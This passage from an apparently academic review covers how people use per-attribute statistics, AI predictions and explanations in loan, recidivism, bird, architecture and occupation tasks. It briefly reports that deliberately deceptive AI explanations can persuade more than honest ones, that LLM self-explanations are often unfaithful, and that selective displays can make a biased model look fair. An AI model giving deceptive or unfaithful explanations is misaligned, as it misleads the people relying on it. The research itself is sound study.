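Task information also differs somewhat from per-attribute statistics. It often consists of the weights in the best formula, which account for overlap between attributes. Suppose large debts and high monthly repayments give a bank the same information about a borrower. The formula splits the effect of that information between the two weights, whereas the loan repayment rates for borrowers with each attribute would both include the full effect.

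Some experimenters did give people a separate figure for each attribute. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) collects summaries of this research. In a 1965 study by Newton, people predicted students' school grades from four attributes, and their predictions improved under all three types of feedback that included each attribute's correlation with the grades. In 1981, Hendrix and Dudycha told people about the correlations at the start of the task, as a display on a loan officer's screen would, and then had them judge 200 cases with two attributes. People without statistical training were unable to use the information.

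In 1988, Sniezek compared statistics with a single past case in an experiment with 84 students. The students could see the average outcome of past cases with the same attribute value, the range that contained the middle half of those outcomes, or the outcome of one such case picked at random. The statistics made predictions more accurate and more consistent. The single case led students to weight the attribute more appropriately but made their predictions less consistent and less accurate. Students who had all of this information got both benefits. They chose the statistics most often but used them too little.

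### Why the information helps

In *To thy own self be true*, Youmans and Stone (2005) asked participants to judge the incomes of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Participants then received information and judged the same people again. Task information made the judgments more accurate, mainly because participants applied their own rules more consistently and spread their estimates less widely, rather than because they corrected the weights they gave each attribute.

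A narrower spread of guesses helps when the attributes are weak predictors. If the best formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with income, they vary only half as much as incomes do. Someone whose guesses vary as much as real incomes will make many guesses that are much too high or too low, even if they give the attributes the right relative weights. Showing people how weakly an attribute predicts the outcome could discourage extreme guesses.

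Youmans and Stone also found that people did best when they received both task information and information about their own judgments, although the latter helped little by itself. Balzer and colleagues found no benefit from the combination in the 1992 baseball experiment. The tasks differed, so it is unclear whether an officer would gain from seeing her own weights next to the correct ones.

### Attributes that tell the officer nothing

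Some of Youmans and Stone's cases included irrelevant facts, to test for the dilution effect, the tendency of irrelevant facts to weaken the influence of relevant ones. Suppose one attribute is four times as common among defaulters as among people who repaid, and another is equally common in both groups. Their likelihood ratios are 4 and 1. The second attribute should change nothing, because multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them the same. An officer who averaged the two ratios would act as if the evidence had a ratio of only 2.5. If 20% of all borrowers default, she would put the chance of default for an applicant with both attributes at 38%, when it is 50%.

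Trained people can make this kind of mistake too. *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback* (Durbin, 1991) describes a study by Gaeth and Shanteau in which trained soil judges classified the texture of soil samples and were influenced by moisture, which is irrelevant to texture. Training reduced this influence and made the judges more accurate, and a follow-up study found that the benefit lasted for a year. In Durbin's own experiment, people who could call up feedback while judging cases with irrelevant attributes weighted the attributes better and judged more consistently and accurately. The feedback covered several things, including people's own weighting and the outcomes, so the experiment does not show which part helped.

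Two other experiments in Holzworth's bibliography suggest how the harm arises. In one by Tsao, the correct weights for three attributes were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but people tended to weight all three equally. In the other, Edgell and Hennessey had 84 students predict an event that happened either 70% or 90% of the time. When the rate was 70%, students relied on it less if the cases had three irrelevant attributes instead of one. When it was 90%, the irrelevant attributes made little or no difference.

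A statistic about one attribute can show that the attribute is irrelevant, but only to someone who knows how common the outcome is overall. If 20% of all borrowers default and 20% of those with a landline default, borrowers with a landline are no more or less likely to default than others. A loan officer who saw only the landline figure might wrongly count the landline in a borrower's favor.

### Two figures of 33%

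Overlap between attributes is a harder problem. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 200 defaulted, so the base rate of default is 20%. Of the defaulters, 120 (60%) had large debts, as did 240 (30%) of the 800 people who repaid. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and among all 360 borrowers with large debts, 33% defaulted. A second attribute, high monthly repayments, has the same figures. A new applicant has both attributes, and the loan officer's screen shows 33% beside each.

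If the attributes are independent given the outcome, meaning that within each group having one makes the other neither more nor less likely, the officer can multiply the likelihood ratios:

odds of default = base-rate odds × first ratio × second ratio = 1/4 × 2 × 2 = 1

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance of default. But many of the people with large debts may well be the same people who have high repayments. If everyone who has one has the other, the second attribute adds no information and the chance is still 33%. The two attributes together could also raise the chance above 50%.

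| How the two attributes are related | Defaulters with both | Repaid, with both | Chance of default with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeats the other | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Independent given the outcome | 72 | 72 | 50% |
| Rarely found together in people who repay | 72 | 24 | 75% |

The screen would look the same in all three cases. These records would be consistent with any answer from 14% to 100%, depending on how many people in each group had both attributes. Even an officer who knew probability theory perfectly could only guess how much the attributes overlap.

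The combined chance of default also depends on the base rate. If two independent attributes each show a 33% chance of default, the combined chance is 50% when 20% of all borrowers default. When a third of all borrowers default, neither attribute is informative and the combined chance is 33%. When half of them default, both attributes lower the risk and the combined chance is 20%. Displaying likelihood ratios instead of percentages would at least show the officer whether each attribute raises or lowers the risk.

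A bank could show how two attributes combine by displaying the default rate among past borrowers who had both. But ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 possible combinations, and the bank will have few or no past borrowers for most of them. A prediction model uses all the records at once to estimate how the attributes jointly predict default. Its prediction therefore contains information about overlap between attributes that an officer can't work out from a list of separate statistics.

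### How much does ignoring overlap cost?

Lehner and Sadigh (2013), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, measured this loss with a computer simulation. They generated random problems in which someone must judge whether a statement is true from four or seven yes-or-no pieces of evidence. They compared Bayes' rule, which multiplies likelihood ratios as in the loan example, with counting the pieces of evidence for and against. They tested two versions of each method, one that accounted for the relations between pieces of evidence and one that ignored them.

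The scores below are standardized mean differences (SMDs) between each method's beliefs about true and false statements, so a higher score means the method better distinguished the two.

| Method | Four pieces of evidence | Seven pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, with overlap | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Counting, with overlap | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| Bayes' rule, ignoring overlap | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Counting, ignoring overlap | 0.63 | 0.66 |

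Adding three more pieces of evidence barely improved the methods when they ignored overlap. Precise likelihood ratios also barely helped, since a simple count did about as well. For a loan officer, this would mean that longer lists of attributes and more exact percentages help little without some idea of how the attributes are related.

The simulation probably exaggerates the problem for lending. Lehner and Sadigh drew every probability at random, so the same piece of evidence could easily count for or against the statement, depending on the other evidence. Dawes argues that experts tend to choose attributes that point the same way whatever the others are. In lending, for example, large debts are usually a bad sign. Ignoring the relations between such attributes should do less harm, although double counting can still be a problem.

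Lehner and Sadigh also added errors to the probabilities, as when someone works from rough estimates. With large errors, four pieces of evidence and no allowance for overlap between them, Bayes' rule gave a true statement less than an 11% chance about 13% of the time, compared with 2.5% of the time for counting. Counting is safer for an officer with unreliable figures, but it is much less likely to strongly support the right answer.

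### Common outcomes and common attributes

Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people give too little weight to how common an outcome is in general. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that people can neglect a second base rate, which is how common the attribute is. In the bank's records, 60% of defaulters had large debts. To turn this into the chance that someone with large debts defaults, an officer has to multiply by the share of borrowers who default and divide by the share who have large debts:

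60% × 20% ÷ 36% = 33%

An officer who skips the multiplication ignores how rare default is, and one who skips the division will overrate common attributes. Suppose 30 of 90 self-employed borrowers defaulted. That is also 33%, so self-employment predicts default as well as large debts do. But the bank has seen 120 defaulters with large debts and only 30 who were self-employed, so an officer who goes by the number of defaulters will think that debts matter far more. Experiments since about 1980 have found that people judge common attributes to be more strongly related to an outcome than rare ones that predict it equally well.

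Shavit gives each correction its own weight, from 0 if a person ignores it to 1 if they apply it fully. Existing theories can explain the two errors in other ways. Nobody has yet tested his central prediction, that an experimenter can change one weight without changing the other.

If he is right, the wording of a statistic matters. "33% of borrowers with large debts defaulted" already includes both corrections, but an officer who reads "60% of defaulters had large debts" has to make them. Many experiments would also miss the second error. When someone decides whether an applicant is more likely to repay or default, the attribute is the same in both cases, so its frequency cancels out. To detect this error, researchers would need to ask for a rating or have people compare different attributes.

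### Predicting reoffending from short and long profiles

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested how well people combine attributes when they know the base rate. They asked 645 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the chance that defendants would reoffend. Dressel and Farid had earlier found that such people were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use. Lin and colleagues suspected that the earlier study's conditions had favoured people, because the profiles were short, participants learned after each case whether they were right, and nearly half of the defendants had reoffended.

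Each participant in the new experiments judged 50 defendants and earned more for accurate probability estimates. The researchers repeatedly told everyone the base rate. Some participants also learned the outcome after each case, and for them the table shows accuracy over the last ten cases. The formula is a statistical model the researchers fitted to the same information.

| Correct predictions | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | Formula |
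|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Arrest for a violent crime (base rate 11%) | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

With a base rate of 48%, people did nearly as well as COMPAS, as in the earlier study. With a base rate of 11%, people without feedback were right only 60% of the time, although they could have reached 89% by predicting that nobody would be arrested. They knew the base rate but greatly overestimated the risk. People who saw the outcomes gradually became less likely to predict an arrest.

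This result can be consistent with Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that hearing the right answers brought no benefit. Feedback here corrected a general overestimate of risk, which the lens model can't detect because ra is a correlation, and a correlation does not change if someone rates every defendant 20 points too high. Lin and colleagues warn that improving how judges rank defendants could be harder.

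The researchers used two other sets of records to see what people do with more information. The short profiles gave age, sex and number of past arrests. The long ones replaced the number of arrests with sentences on ten risk factors, such as criminal history, employment and drug or alcohol use. All ten were relevant to risk, since they came from an established risk questionnaire, the LSI-R.

People ranked defendants by risk about as well as the formulas did when the profiles were short. Longer profiles improved the formulas' rankings but barely changed people's. The table shows the share of all reoffenders who were in the half of defendants rated riskiest, for long profiles without feedback. Random ratings would give 50%.

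| Reoffenders found in the riskiest half | People | LSI-R | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under supervision in a midwestern state (29% rearrested) | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| People on probation in a southwestern state (9% reimprisoned) | 58% | 74% | 80% |

The additional facts did not confuse people, but people could not use them. Statistics on how each risk factor relates to reoffending might have helped, but Lin and colleagues did not provide any. The only statistic they displayed was the base rate, and people largely failed to use it until they had seen outcomes for themselves, so displaying an accurate figure may not be enough to change people's judgments.

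### Statistics beside an AI's prediction

None of the experiments in this section put per-attribute statistics and an AI's prediction on the same screen. The lens-model studies mostly predate today's decision-support software, and Lin and colleagues tested people and algorithms separately. Experiments on AI explanations have mostly tested other displays, such as the attributions and similar cases in Chen and colleagues' study. We therefore largely have to infer what statistics would add to a prediction.

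The closest comparison is a 1992 experiment by Tape, Kripal and Wigton, who taught 60 medical students to predict the risk of death from heart disease from five risk factors, each either present or absent. The students practised on 173 simulated patients. One group saw the correct probability for each patient, much as they would see an AI's prediction. A second group saw the correct weights of the five factors next to the weights they had been using. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

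Students who learned the probabilities became much better at estimating the general level of risk and at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Those who saw only the weights did no better than those who saw neither. Task information had helped Youmans and Stone's participants, but the weights didn't help these students, perhaps because they were all already highly consistent. Tape and colleagues suggest that weights are more useful when the attributes relate to the outcome in complicated ways and people don't know how to combine them. The experiment measured what students had learned from practice, so it doesn't show how they would decide with both kinds of information in front of them.

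Displaying both could also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI correctly predicts a 50% chance of default for the applicant with two independent attributes, and the screen also shows a likelihood ratio of 2 beside each attribute. The prediction already includes both attributes. An officer who treated the ratios as further evidence would multiply the odds by four and get 80%. The investors in Bauer and colleagues' game seem to have made the same kind of mistake.

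The statistics might still help an officer notice a faulty prediction. If the AI predicted 5% for an applicant with two attributes that each go with a 33% default rate, she would have good reason to look for an entry error or something else in the profile that justified the low figure. A prediction of 33% would be harder to judge, because the statistics would be the same whether the AI had failed to use one of the attributes or had correctly learned that one adds no information beyond the other.

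## What happens when an explanation is wrong or merely persuasive?

The explanation beside a prediction may not be sound, though a loan officer who checks the prediction against it assumes that it is. Some explanations misdescribe what the model did, some accurately describe bad reasoning, and some are persuasive whether or not the prediction is right. Experiments show that faulty explanations change how often people follow an AI, though not always in the expected direction. There is weaker evidence that they also leave people with false beliefs.

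*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's computation, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reader can usually judge only its plausibility.

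### What an officer could notice

A faithful explanation helps someone spot a wrong prediction only if they know something that conflicts with the reasons given. Suppose the loan model adds three points for an applicant's six years in her job, but her employer announced last week that it is closing. The attribution is faithful because the model did add three points, but the prediction is now too high. Only an officer who has read the news can tell that the points are undeserved, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

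An unfaithful explanation can also accompany a correct prediction. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a man will default, based on his debts, but the explanation gives his short time in the job as the reason. If his profile lists 15 years in the job, the officer can see that the explanation is wrong, but she may then reject the prediction too. If he did start last month, the explanation looks sensible, and she can't tell from one case that the model didn't use job tenure. She would have to compare many cases to find that applicants who differ only in tenure get the same prediction. Until then, she may be following good advice while learning something false about the model, and perhaps about borrowers.

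Some facts can support either prediction. Six years in one job can be evidence of stability or of a stalled career. Software that writes well can use such facts to argue for whichever prediction was made, without saying anything false. The officer could check for this by asking for the opposite argument and seeing whether it is just as good.

How much a convincing explanation should raise her confidence depends on how often wrong predictions come with one too:

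odds that the prediction is right = odds before reading × (share of right predictions with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong predictions with one)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and 95% of its predictions come with a convincing explanation, whether they are right or wrong. Reading a convincing explanation then leaves the chance that the prediction is right at 80%. If instead the explanation is convincing for 90% of the right predictions but only 45% of the wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the chance to 89%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 42%, which is a useful warning. Better writing can remove that warning by making explanations for wrong predictions as convincing as those for right ones.

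### Identifying birds with mismatched explanations

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to faulty explanations by asking 136 people to identify birds in photographs. The researchers recruited mainly people with some knowledge of birds and used a short test to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. For each of 12 photographs, participants named the species unaided, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

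About half the participants saw a short text describing the bird's features. The others saw the three photographs from the training data most similar to the bird in question, without species names. The AI was right about six of the 12 birds and wrong about the other six. In each set of six, three explanations matched the AI's answer and three did not. A mismatched text might wrongly say that a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head. In a mismatched set of photographs, at least two showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

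| Correct identifications | Text: alone → with AI | Photographs: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 6% → 46% | 8% → 43% |
| Experts | 48% → 57% | 46% → 55% |

Since the AI alone was right half the time, the experts achieved complementary performance and the non-experts did not. But the researchers had chosen the photographs to make the AI fail this often. In the larger collection they chose from, the AI identified about 86% of the birds correctly, and experts like these would have had trouble improving on that.

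Mismatched explanations led people to reject some of the AI's right answers. Non-experts who had first named the wrong species switched to the AI's right answer 26 percentage points less often when the photographs did not match it. When the explanation was text, the difference was only three points. A non-expert can see that three photographs show different-looking birds, but has to know what a Cerulean Warbler looks like to spot a mistake in a description of its head.

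When the AI was wrong, experts who had first named the right species kept their answer 29% of the time if the photographs matched the AI's answer and 57% of the time if they did not. The explanations that the researchers classed as correct therefore misled experts the most. Three consistent photographs of the wrong species evidently made that species look like a good answer. With text explanations, experts instead kept slightly more of their right answers when the text matched the AI's wrong answer.

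In both formats, when the explanation matched the advice, people were more willing to accept right advice and less willing to reject wrong advice. The first effect raises accuracy and the second lowers it, and the researchers found no significant overall effect of mismatches on accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues called an explanation "incorrect" if it did not fit the AI's answer, whether or not it reflected the model's computation. For one photograph of a Tennessee Warbler, the AI answered Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three similar photographs in the explanation showed Tennessee Warblers, so an expert could find the right answer there. Such cases may account for some of the benefit of mismatched photographs. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer alone, so it can't show whether matching photographs misled experts or mismatched ones warned them.

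### Words, pictures and cognitive style

The researchers also asked participants whether they found it easier to take in words or pictures, which psychologists call a verbal or visual cognitive style. People with a verbal style identified 64% of the birds correctly when the text matched the AI's answer and 51% when it did not. Accuracy fell less for people with a visual style, from 50% to 44%. The researchers suggest that verbal people rely more on text, so their accuracy drops more when it is wrong.

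This finding is tentative. With 136 people divided between two formats and four combinations of styles, each group had about 17 people on average, and the researchers counted any result with p below 0.1 as significant. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about whether cognitive styles exist in a form that a questionnaire can measure reliably. The evidence is far too weak for a bank to choose the format of each officer's display on this basis. Knowledge of birds had a clearer effect, since experts were more accurate with the AI than non-experts and better at resisting its mistakes.

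### Can a false explanation damage later knowledge?

People who follow correct advice for a wrong reason may do badly when they have to decide alone. Psychologists such as Elizabeth Loftus have shown that false information can distort people's memory of an event, which they call the misinformation effect. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect from AI explanations.

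In one study, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then 12 more in one of four conditions, then another six alone. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's answer, and the other two also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The AI's answer was always right, but some of the explanations were incorrect. They mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but belonged to a different style from the one the AI had named. Someone new to architecture therefore couldn't find the mistake by looking at the building, but could open a page that described the three styles.

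Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human graders.

| | No AI | Answer only | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, before | 54.2% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 52.1% |
| Correct, in the main task | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Correct, alone afterwards | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
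| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

(The first row subtracts each group's reported improvement from its final accuracy.)

While they had the AI's help, people shown incorrect explanations did worse than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021). The AI's answers were all correct, so the incorrect explanations seem to have led some people to reject correct answers. People shown incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse than people who saw only the AI's answers.

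Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task afterwards, but their accuracy figures don't support this very well. When they worked alone again, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 63.3%, compared with 65.4% for people who had seen only the answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They scored nine points lower than people who had seen correct explanations (p = 0.085), but they had also started almost seven points lower. The incorrect-explanation group improved by 11.2 points and the correct-explanation group by 13.7, and the difference between these gains was far from significant.

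The descriptions provide better evidence of harm. When describing what distinguishes the styles, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored about eight points lower than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). They could still recognise the styles about as well, perhaps because 12 correctly labelled buildings had taught them what each style looks like. A loan officer in that position might make acceptable lending decisions but give applicants false reasons for them.

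People who had seen correct explanations scored slightly lower on the descriptions than people who had seen only the answers. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) likewise found that explanations improved people's classification of images while the AI was present but had no notable lasting benefit. The explanations also made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. The format of the explanation made little or no difference.

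The architecture study lasted about 15 minutes, and every explanation shown to the incorrect-explanation group was wrong. A real system would mix good and bad explanations over months or years. Longer exposure might do more damage, as the researchers fear, but feedback on real outcomes might also correct some of it. In Bauer and colleagues' study, property experts carried a pattern from AI explanations into a new city, so a lasting effect is plausible.

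*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that most experiments on faulty explanations measure how accurate people are with the AI, not how well they understand it. If accuracy drops, people may have misunderstood the model or simply stopped trusting it. Experimenters also tend to compare clearly right explanations with clearly wrong ones, which leaves open whether a moderately faithful attribution helps people understand a model less than a highly faithful one does. A bank choosing between methods such as LIME and SHAP would need to know this.

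### Do people believe plausible but unfaithful reasons?

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested plausible but unfaithful explanations, which they call bogus. Participants judged whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had won or lost, and fewer followed the AI when they saw bogus explanations than when they saw none. They tended to go with their own intuition about the song, and a stated reason may have given them something to disagree with.

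Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations did influence people in logic puzzles, even though the AI's advice was accurate, which they call the "XAI halo effect". People may depend more on the reasoning they are shown for a logic puzzle than for a song, because a puzzle has an answer they have to work out. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but they suggest that plausibility alone is not enough to predict whether an explanation will persuade people.

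### Explanations written by language models

A large language model (LLM) can write an explanation in two ways. It can turn existing attributions, such as SHAP values, into prose, for example "Her income raises the estimate by 12 points, but her debts lower it by 20." An officer or auditor can check that sentence against the SHAP values. An LLM can also make the prediction itself and then explain it, but then there are no separate figures to check the explanation against. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Randl and colleagues in which such self-explanations often did not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.

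Participants in a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues found a written account of SHAP values more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases. They also understood the model's reasoning much better with the written account, but it did not change how often their own decisions agreed with the AI's.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Marusich also worked on the 2021 experiment in which showing rules beside income and reoffending predictions brought no significant gain. In the new one, 320 people recruited online judged either whether someone had a high income or whether a student had passed a course. They saw a table of attributes and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 72–76% of the time on incomes and 67–69% on students.

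A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw a short explanation by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write neutrally, somewhat persuasively or extremely persuasively. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and people could answer only once it was complete. After six practice cases, each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

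The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). The explanations did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but the neutral version raised reliance most clearly. The somewhat persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the increase was smaller with the extremely persuasive version. Perhaps people distrusted its exaggerated and manipulative language. That language also makes it hard to treat the three versions as steps on a single scale of persuasiveness.

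Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. With explanations, people followed more of the wrong predictions, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirmation.

Equal increases in how often people follow the AI's right and wrong predictions would raise accuracy, because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, and people follow five more of every 100 right predictions and five more of every 100 wrong ones, accuracy should rise by two percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss that gain, so it can't rule out a small benefit or a small loss. The experiment does suggest that people became worse at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

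The other measures showed no benefit from explanations. Of the 80 people who saw only the prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 25 of those who saw neutral explanations, 18 of those who saw somewhat persuasive ones and 19 of those who saw extremely persuasive ones. These differences were not significant. Explanations did not noticeably change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive text, even though timing started only when the whole text was on the screen.

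GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers compared its explanations with newer models' answers to the same prompts and expect that people would respond similarly to the newer ones, but they did not test this on people. Extra reliance on a more accurate model would do less harm, but people would get less practice at spotting mistakes and might catch a smaller share of them.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

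A longer explanation seems to make people more likely to change their minds when classifying news. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged whether American political articles leaned left, right or neither way. They answered and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-4's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation, and answered again.

The odds of switching to a different answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones (p < 0.01). For example, if 10% of answers changed with a brief explanation, threefold odds would mean that 25% changed with a detailed one. People also became more confident after seeing the AI's label and explanation, whether or not the label matched the reference label.

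A switch in this experiment is hard to classify as good or bad because the reference labels describe the publisher. A balanced article in a left-leaning newspaper counts as left, so a reader who overrules that label after studying a detailed explanation may be right. Wang and colleagues therefore see a benefit, that detailed explanations help people interpret an article, and a risk, that people become more confident without good reason. The comparison between brief and detailed explanations also doesn't show what either adds to a bare label.

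Unjustified confidence is easier to see in tasks with definite answers. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated an LLM's accuracy when it explained its answers. They also cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson that used logic questions from the American law school admission test. LLM answers raised people's accuracy by 10%, but when the experimenters made the LLM wrong half the time, people using it were 4% less accurate than the LLM alone. A warning that stayed on the screen tended to improve reliance, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down.

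### When readers can see that something is wrong

People do sometimes catch a bad explanation. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, a route that crossed a wall exposed the AI's mistake. Chen and colleagues found that people usually rejected a wrong prediction when the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases on the screen. When it had been wrong about only one, people compared the cases more carefully and thought harder about what different attribute values meant. In the bird study, experts were almost twice as likely to keep a right answer when the photographs contradicted the AI.

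People responded to visible inconsistencies in all three experiments, but some inconsistencies were better evidence of an AI error than others. A route through a wall, or a pair of similar cases that the AI had got wrong, appeared only when the AI was wrong. In the bird experiment, however, the researchers gave mismatched explanations to half the right answers and half the wrong ones. A mismatch by itself was therefore no evidence of an error, and people who became suspicious rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. In a real system, mismatches may well be more common when the AI is wrong. A designer can check this on past cases before deciding whether to encourage users to look for mismatches.

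The reader must also be able to recognise the visible fault. An LLM can describe a building's real features but connect them with the wrong style, as in the architecture study, and the explanation will look consistent to anyone who doesn't know the styles. beSpacific's *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* reports that deliberately misleading explanations can persuade people more than honest ones, although people find them less credible when the stated reason is logically irrelevant to the claim.

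In fact-checking, the reader can consult the evidence directly. An AI that judges a claim to be true can argue for that verdict or explain what makes it uncertain. Suppose one source reports that a bank closed 40 branches last year and another reports 25. An argument for the verdict might mention only the first source, while an explanation of the uncertainty would point out the disagreement, so the reader would know which figures to check. Sun has worked on such explanations and on the role of evidence in helping people validate an AI's verdicts.

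Sources would help a loan officer less, because an explanation can cite every document accurately and still support the wrong prediction. The officer could use an applicant's payslip and credit record only to catch an explanation that misstates her income or debts.

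## What happens when the attributes shown are race, sex or stand-ins for them?

Suppose a loan officer's attribution display includes the line "female: −4". She might notice that the model gives women lower scores and correct for it, as many advocates of explanations hope. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) quotes a *Forbes* article claiming that financial companies use explainable AI to make sure their loan-rate decisions are fair. The officer might instead take the line as evidence that women are bad borrowers and mark the applicant down again. Or she might start rejecting the model's advice about women in general, including the good advice.

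Most of the experiments below treat decisions as fair when they are wrong equally often for each group. If a bank rejects 30% of the women who would have repaid and 15% of the men who would have, the gap in error rates is 15 percentage points.

### Professors and teachers

Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Recruiters use software to infer occupations from web pages, and a professor whom it misclassifies as a teacher may never see a suitable job. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, which were right for eight biographies and wrong for six. All six mistakes followed a gender stereotype, as the AI labeled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

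One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw LIME highlights on the words that mattered most, but each group's highlights came from a different model. One model used only words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used only words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so both groups saw the same recommendations with different highlights.

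Neither kind of highlight made people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words (p = 0.26). People who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often than people who saw job-related words. They also overrode significantly more of the AI's correct recommendations than people who saw no highlights, and they were no better at identifying the wrong ones.

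The overrides did change who was misclassified. Without highlights, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but only 22% of the men. Gendered highlights cut this gap from 19 points to 10, because people became more likely to call a woman a professor when the AI had recommended "teacher", whether or not she was one. With these highlights, people also tended to mistake more of the men professors for teachers.

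The gap widened with job-related highlights. People corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men, which left more men teachers labelled as professors. Schoeffer and colleagues describe this as reinforcing stereotypes, but that explains only part of the result, because people also mistook more women teachers for professors. The job-related words may have made people more likely to choose "professor" for everyone, especially for men.

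### Smaller gaps without better judgement

It may seem odd that decisions can become fairer when people are no better at spotting mistakes. The 14 biographies included four women professors and three men professors. Someone who always followed the AI would have mislabelled three of the four women and none of the men, a gap of 75 points. If a person instead overrides a share *o* of the recommendations at random, the gap in percentage points is

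gap = [75 × (1 − o) + 25 × o] − 100 × o = 75 − 150 × o

The part in square brackets is the error rate for women, and 100 × o is the error rate for men. Overriding 30% of the recommendations at random cuts the gap between the two rates to 30 points. Labeling every biography by coin toss removes the gap, because half the professors of each sex then get the wrong label, but it also lowers accuracy over all 14 biographies from 57% to 50%.

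A smaller gap therefore does not prove that people have spotted the model's mistakes. Some people might still prefer it, since women no longer bear most of the errors, but it harms some people whom the AI had labelled correctly. The benefit also depends on the direction of the model's mistakes. The researchers chose mistakes that followed the stereotype, so any shift in decisions against the stereotype tended to shrink the gap. If a model's mistakes ran against the stereotype, the same shift would widen it.

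People overrode the AI more when they thought it unfair. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its fairness at 3.5 on average when they saw job-related words and 2.5 when they saw gendered ones. People who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Those who thought it less fair overrode both right and wrong recommendations more often. They gave these ratings after the task, so disagreeing with the AI may have lowered their opinion of it rather than the other way round.

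The two models made the same recommendations, including the same mistakes about women, but one looked much fairer. A company could exploit this by displaying only innocent-looking attributes, a practice critics call fairwashing.

### The same risk score for black and white defendants

Green and Chen (2019) found in *Disparate Interactions* that people used the same risk scores differently depending on the defendant's race. They asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the chance that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 real defendants from past records. About half saw only the defendants' profiles, and the rest also saw a model's risk scores. The model did not use race or sex, but the profiles included both because judges know them.

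For each defendant, the researchers calculated how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

If people estimate the risk at 30% without the score, the score is 40%, and people who see it estimate 37%, the score's influence is 0.7.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
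| Influence of a score above people's unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Influence of a score below it | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Estimates higher than the score | 30% | 22% |
| Estimates lower than the score | 29% | 37% |

People were more willing to raise their estimates for black defendants than for white ones when the score suggested it (p = 0.02). Green and Chen report this as a 26% stronger influence, but the difference in the estimates themselves was small. High scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.076).

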